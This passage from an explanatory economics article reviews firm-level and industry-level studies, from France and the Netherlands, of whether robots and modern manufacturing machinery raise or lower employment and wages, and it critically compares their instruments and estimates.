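The federation represents companies that sell robots, so it has an interest in denying that robots eliminate jobs. Its figures are also a poor rebuttal, because they compare robots worldwide with jobs in one industry in one country and begin six years after the period studied, when American carmakers were still recovering from the recession. Many of the estimated losses were in shops and on building sites, which car industry figures leave out. The federation has a point about timing, since the local design gives job gains after 2010. Those gains make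 the earlier estimate a poor guide to later years but do not contradict it.

The federation also cited research finding that companies that use technology effectively are ten times as productive as others. Such comparisons are weak evidence of what the technology did, because companies that are already productive are more likely to buy it.

### Two French studies with opposite results

Studies of firms in Canada, Denmark, France, Spain and the United States mostly find that companies employ more people after they buy robots. But growing companies also buy more machines, so the growth may be the reason they bought robots. Two groups of economists have tried to separate cause from effect with French data, and they disagree.

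Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2020), in *Modern Manufacturing Capital, Labor Demand, and Product Market Dynamics*, use a shift-share instrument in which foreign suppliers of machinery take the place of industries. French firms tend to keep buying from the same suppliers. If Dutch makers of food machinery improve their products, a French firm that already buys from them benefits more than a competitor that buys elsewhere. The instrument is

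Instrument(firm) = Σ share(firm, n) × g(n)

where n is a combination of supplier country and type of machine, and the share is its part of the firm's machinery imports from 1996 to 2000. The shift g(n) is the growth in imports of those machines by Switzerland and the EU countries other than France:

g(n) = (later imports − earlier imports) / (later imports + earlier imports)

The periods are five years long and run from 2001 to 2015. Suppose other countries' imports of Dutch food machinery rise from 100 to 150, which gives a g of 0.2, and g for Italian packaging machines is −0.1. A French firm that split its machinery purchases equally between the two has an instrument value of 0.05.

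The design covers 149 supplier countries and 185 types of machine, equivalent to 268 equally important shifts, compared with about two in the American robot design for 2004 to 2016. In the June 2022 draft, a firm that increases its machinery by 10% employs about 3.7% more people (an elasticity of 0.368, standard error 0.126). Its sales also rise, its wages do not change significantly, and its competitors employ fewer people.

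Aghion and colleagues then repeat the analysis for whole industries, so the estimate includes competitors' losses. The elasticity is 0.932 (0.173), or 0.588 (0.262) without firms that enter or leave the industry. It is larger than the figure for single firms, although it should be smaller if French competitors lose business. Aghion and colleagues explain this by trade, since French firms that invest can take sales from foreign ones. They find gains only in industries that face strong import competition, which supports this explanation. A boom in demand across Europe could produce a similar result, because it would lead Swiss and French firms in the same industry to buy the same machines and hire more people. The instrument is unrelated to earlier employment growth, but this doesn't rule out a boom that began later.

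Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes*, study robots alone. Of 57,110 French manufacturing firms between 1994 and 2013, 859 imported robots. These firms were already growing faster than others in the five years before their first purchase, and their lead in employment shrank afterwards. To isolate the effect of robots, Bonfiglioli and colleagues calculate how likely each firm was to automate:

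exposure(firm) = robot intensity of the other firms in its industry × replaceable share of its workers in 1994

The regression relates each firm's annual employment growth to the product of robot intensity and a measure of replaceable workers. Robot intensity is the stock of imported robots relative to all capital, and replaceable workers are those in occupations such as welding and assembly. The regression also controls separately for each of these two measures and for narrowly defined industries.

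The coefficient is −0.094 (standard error about 0.045). The replaceable share is 0.52 in a typical firm with many replaceable workers and 0.20 in one with few, a difference of 0.32. Robot intensity differs by 12.12, in the paper's units, between industries at the 25th and 75th percentiles. An increase of that size lowers annual employment growth in the firm with many replaceable workers by 12.12 × 0.32 × 0.094, or 0.36 percentage points, relative to the firm with few.

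This result is fragile. The coefficient is only about two standard errors from zero. It becomes 0.248 and insignificant when Bonfiglioli and colleagues measure robot intensity with American data from the International Federation of Robotics, though these data distinguish only 13 manufacturing industries. The coefficient is −0.094 even among firms that never imported a robot. Some of them may have bought robots from French suppliers, and others may have lost customers to firms that automated. But the result would look the same if firms with many welders and assemblers were shrinking for some other reason, especially in industries suited to robots.

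### What counts as automation

Bonfiglioli and colleagues attribute the conflict to different definitions of automation. Aghion and colleagues measure investment by the value of all industrial equipment on a firm's books, and even their narrower list of automating machines includes conveyors, looms and computer-controlled machine tools. Much of this equipment may help workers rather than replace them. When Bonfiglioli and colleagues add other machines for lifting, loading and welding to their measure, the coefficient shrinks to −0.044 and is no longer significant.

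That only partly supports their explanation. The two coefficients are on different scales, and both are imprecise. With the broader measure, the estimated losses become statistically insignificant but do not turn into gains. The studies also use different samples, since Aghion and colleagues' instrument works only for firms that import machinery.

Aghion and colleagues reply that the broad measure is more useful because robots make up less than 0.3% of spending on equipment, and a government that taxes or subsidises investment affects all kinds of machines. *What Are the Labor and Product Market Effects of Automation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2021) reported an elasticity of 0.426 for firms and found no change in labour's share of income. The 2022 draft replaces "automation" in the title with "modern manufacturing capital", in keeping with this argument. It also finds that labour's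 share of value added falls, which suggests that some of the machines took over workers' tasks.

Both results could be right, since in the task model only newly automated tasks displace workers. The instrument of Aghion and colleagues works through better or cheaper machines, many of which do work that firms had already automated, while Bonfiglioli and colleagues select firms whose workers do tasks that robots could newly take over. *The local labor market effects of modern manufacturing capital* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2023) also finds more jobs and higher wages in French commuting zones where firms invested more. It follows places before and after investment without an instrument, so the result may reflect booming places investing more.

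### Adopters gain and rivals lose

A firm can grow after buying robots while employment in its industry falls. *Competing with Robots*, by Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, illustrates this in its appendix with data on 55,390 French manufacturers between 2010 and 2015. Only 598 bought robots, but these were large firms that accounted for about 20% of all hours worked. Hours grew by about 3.5% more at adopters than at similar firms (standard error 2.2). Hours at a firm whose competitors all adopted robots would fall by about 25% (standard error 10.7) relative to a firm whose competitors adopted none.

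To calculate the effect on all of manufacturing, they multiply each figure by how much employment it applies to. Adopters have 20% of employment, and the average firm, weighted by employment, has competitors with robots for 15.6% of its market:

0.20 × 3.5% − 0.156 × 25% = 0.7% − 3.9% = −3.2%

Adopters also sell more per worker than other firms. Allowing for this raises the 15.6% to 19.3% and the loss to 4.1%.

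The total depends heavily on the estimate for competitors, whose 95% interval runs from about −46% to −4%. When firms are compared within broader industries, the estimate for competitors shrinks to −11% and the total loss to 1.2%. This analysis also lacks an instrument for robot adoption, so competitors may have been declining for other reasons. A separate regression across 240 industries also gives a negative estimate, about 1.6 standard errors from zero.

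Like the comparison of commuting zones, the calculation leaves out any effect common to all manufacturers, such as higher demand for French goods that have become cheaper. But a zone's exposure depends on its industries, not on which of its firms bought robots. The estimate for zones therefore includes both the gains of adopters and the losses of their rivals in other exposed towns, while a study of adopters alone would measure only the gains.

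### Which workers gain and lose

Growth at a firm also doesn't mean that its existing workers benefit. In *Robots and Workers*, accepted by the *Journal of Labor Economics*, Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025) follow 333,000 Dutch workers from 2009 to 2020. They classify a firm as a robot adopter if its total robot imports in customs and trade records exceed about €2,500. Most industrial robots cost far more, so some of these firms may have bought only parts, but the results are similar with other thresholds.

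Compared with similar firms, firms that adopt robots produce about 15% more and employ 4% more people, while labour's share of value added falls by about five percentage points. Hourly wages fall by 5.4% for workers whose tasks robots can take over, such as blue-collar workers in routine jobs, and rise by 3.4% for other workers. The first group also works fewer hours and is less likely to stay employed.

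Part of this gap exists because adopters already employed better-paid people in non-automated jobs before they bought robots. When Acemoglu and colleagues compare the same person before and after adoption, the wage loss is 1% and the gain is 1.5%. Firms whose competitors adopt robots employ fewer people, as in France. Average wages at these firms rise, but the gains go to workers in tasks that robots can't do, while workers in replaceable tasks lose, as they do at adopting firms.
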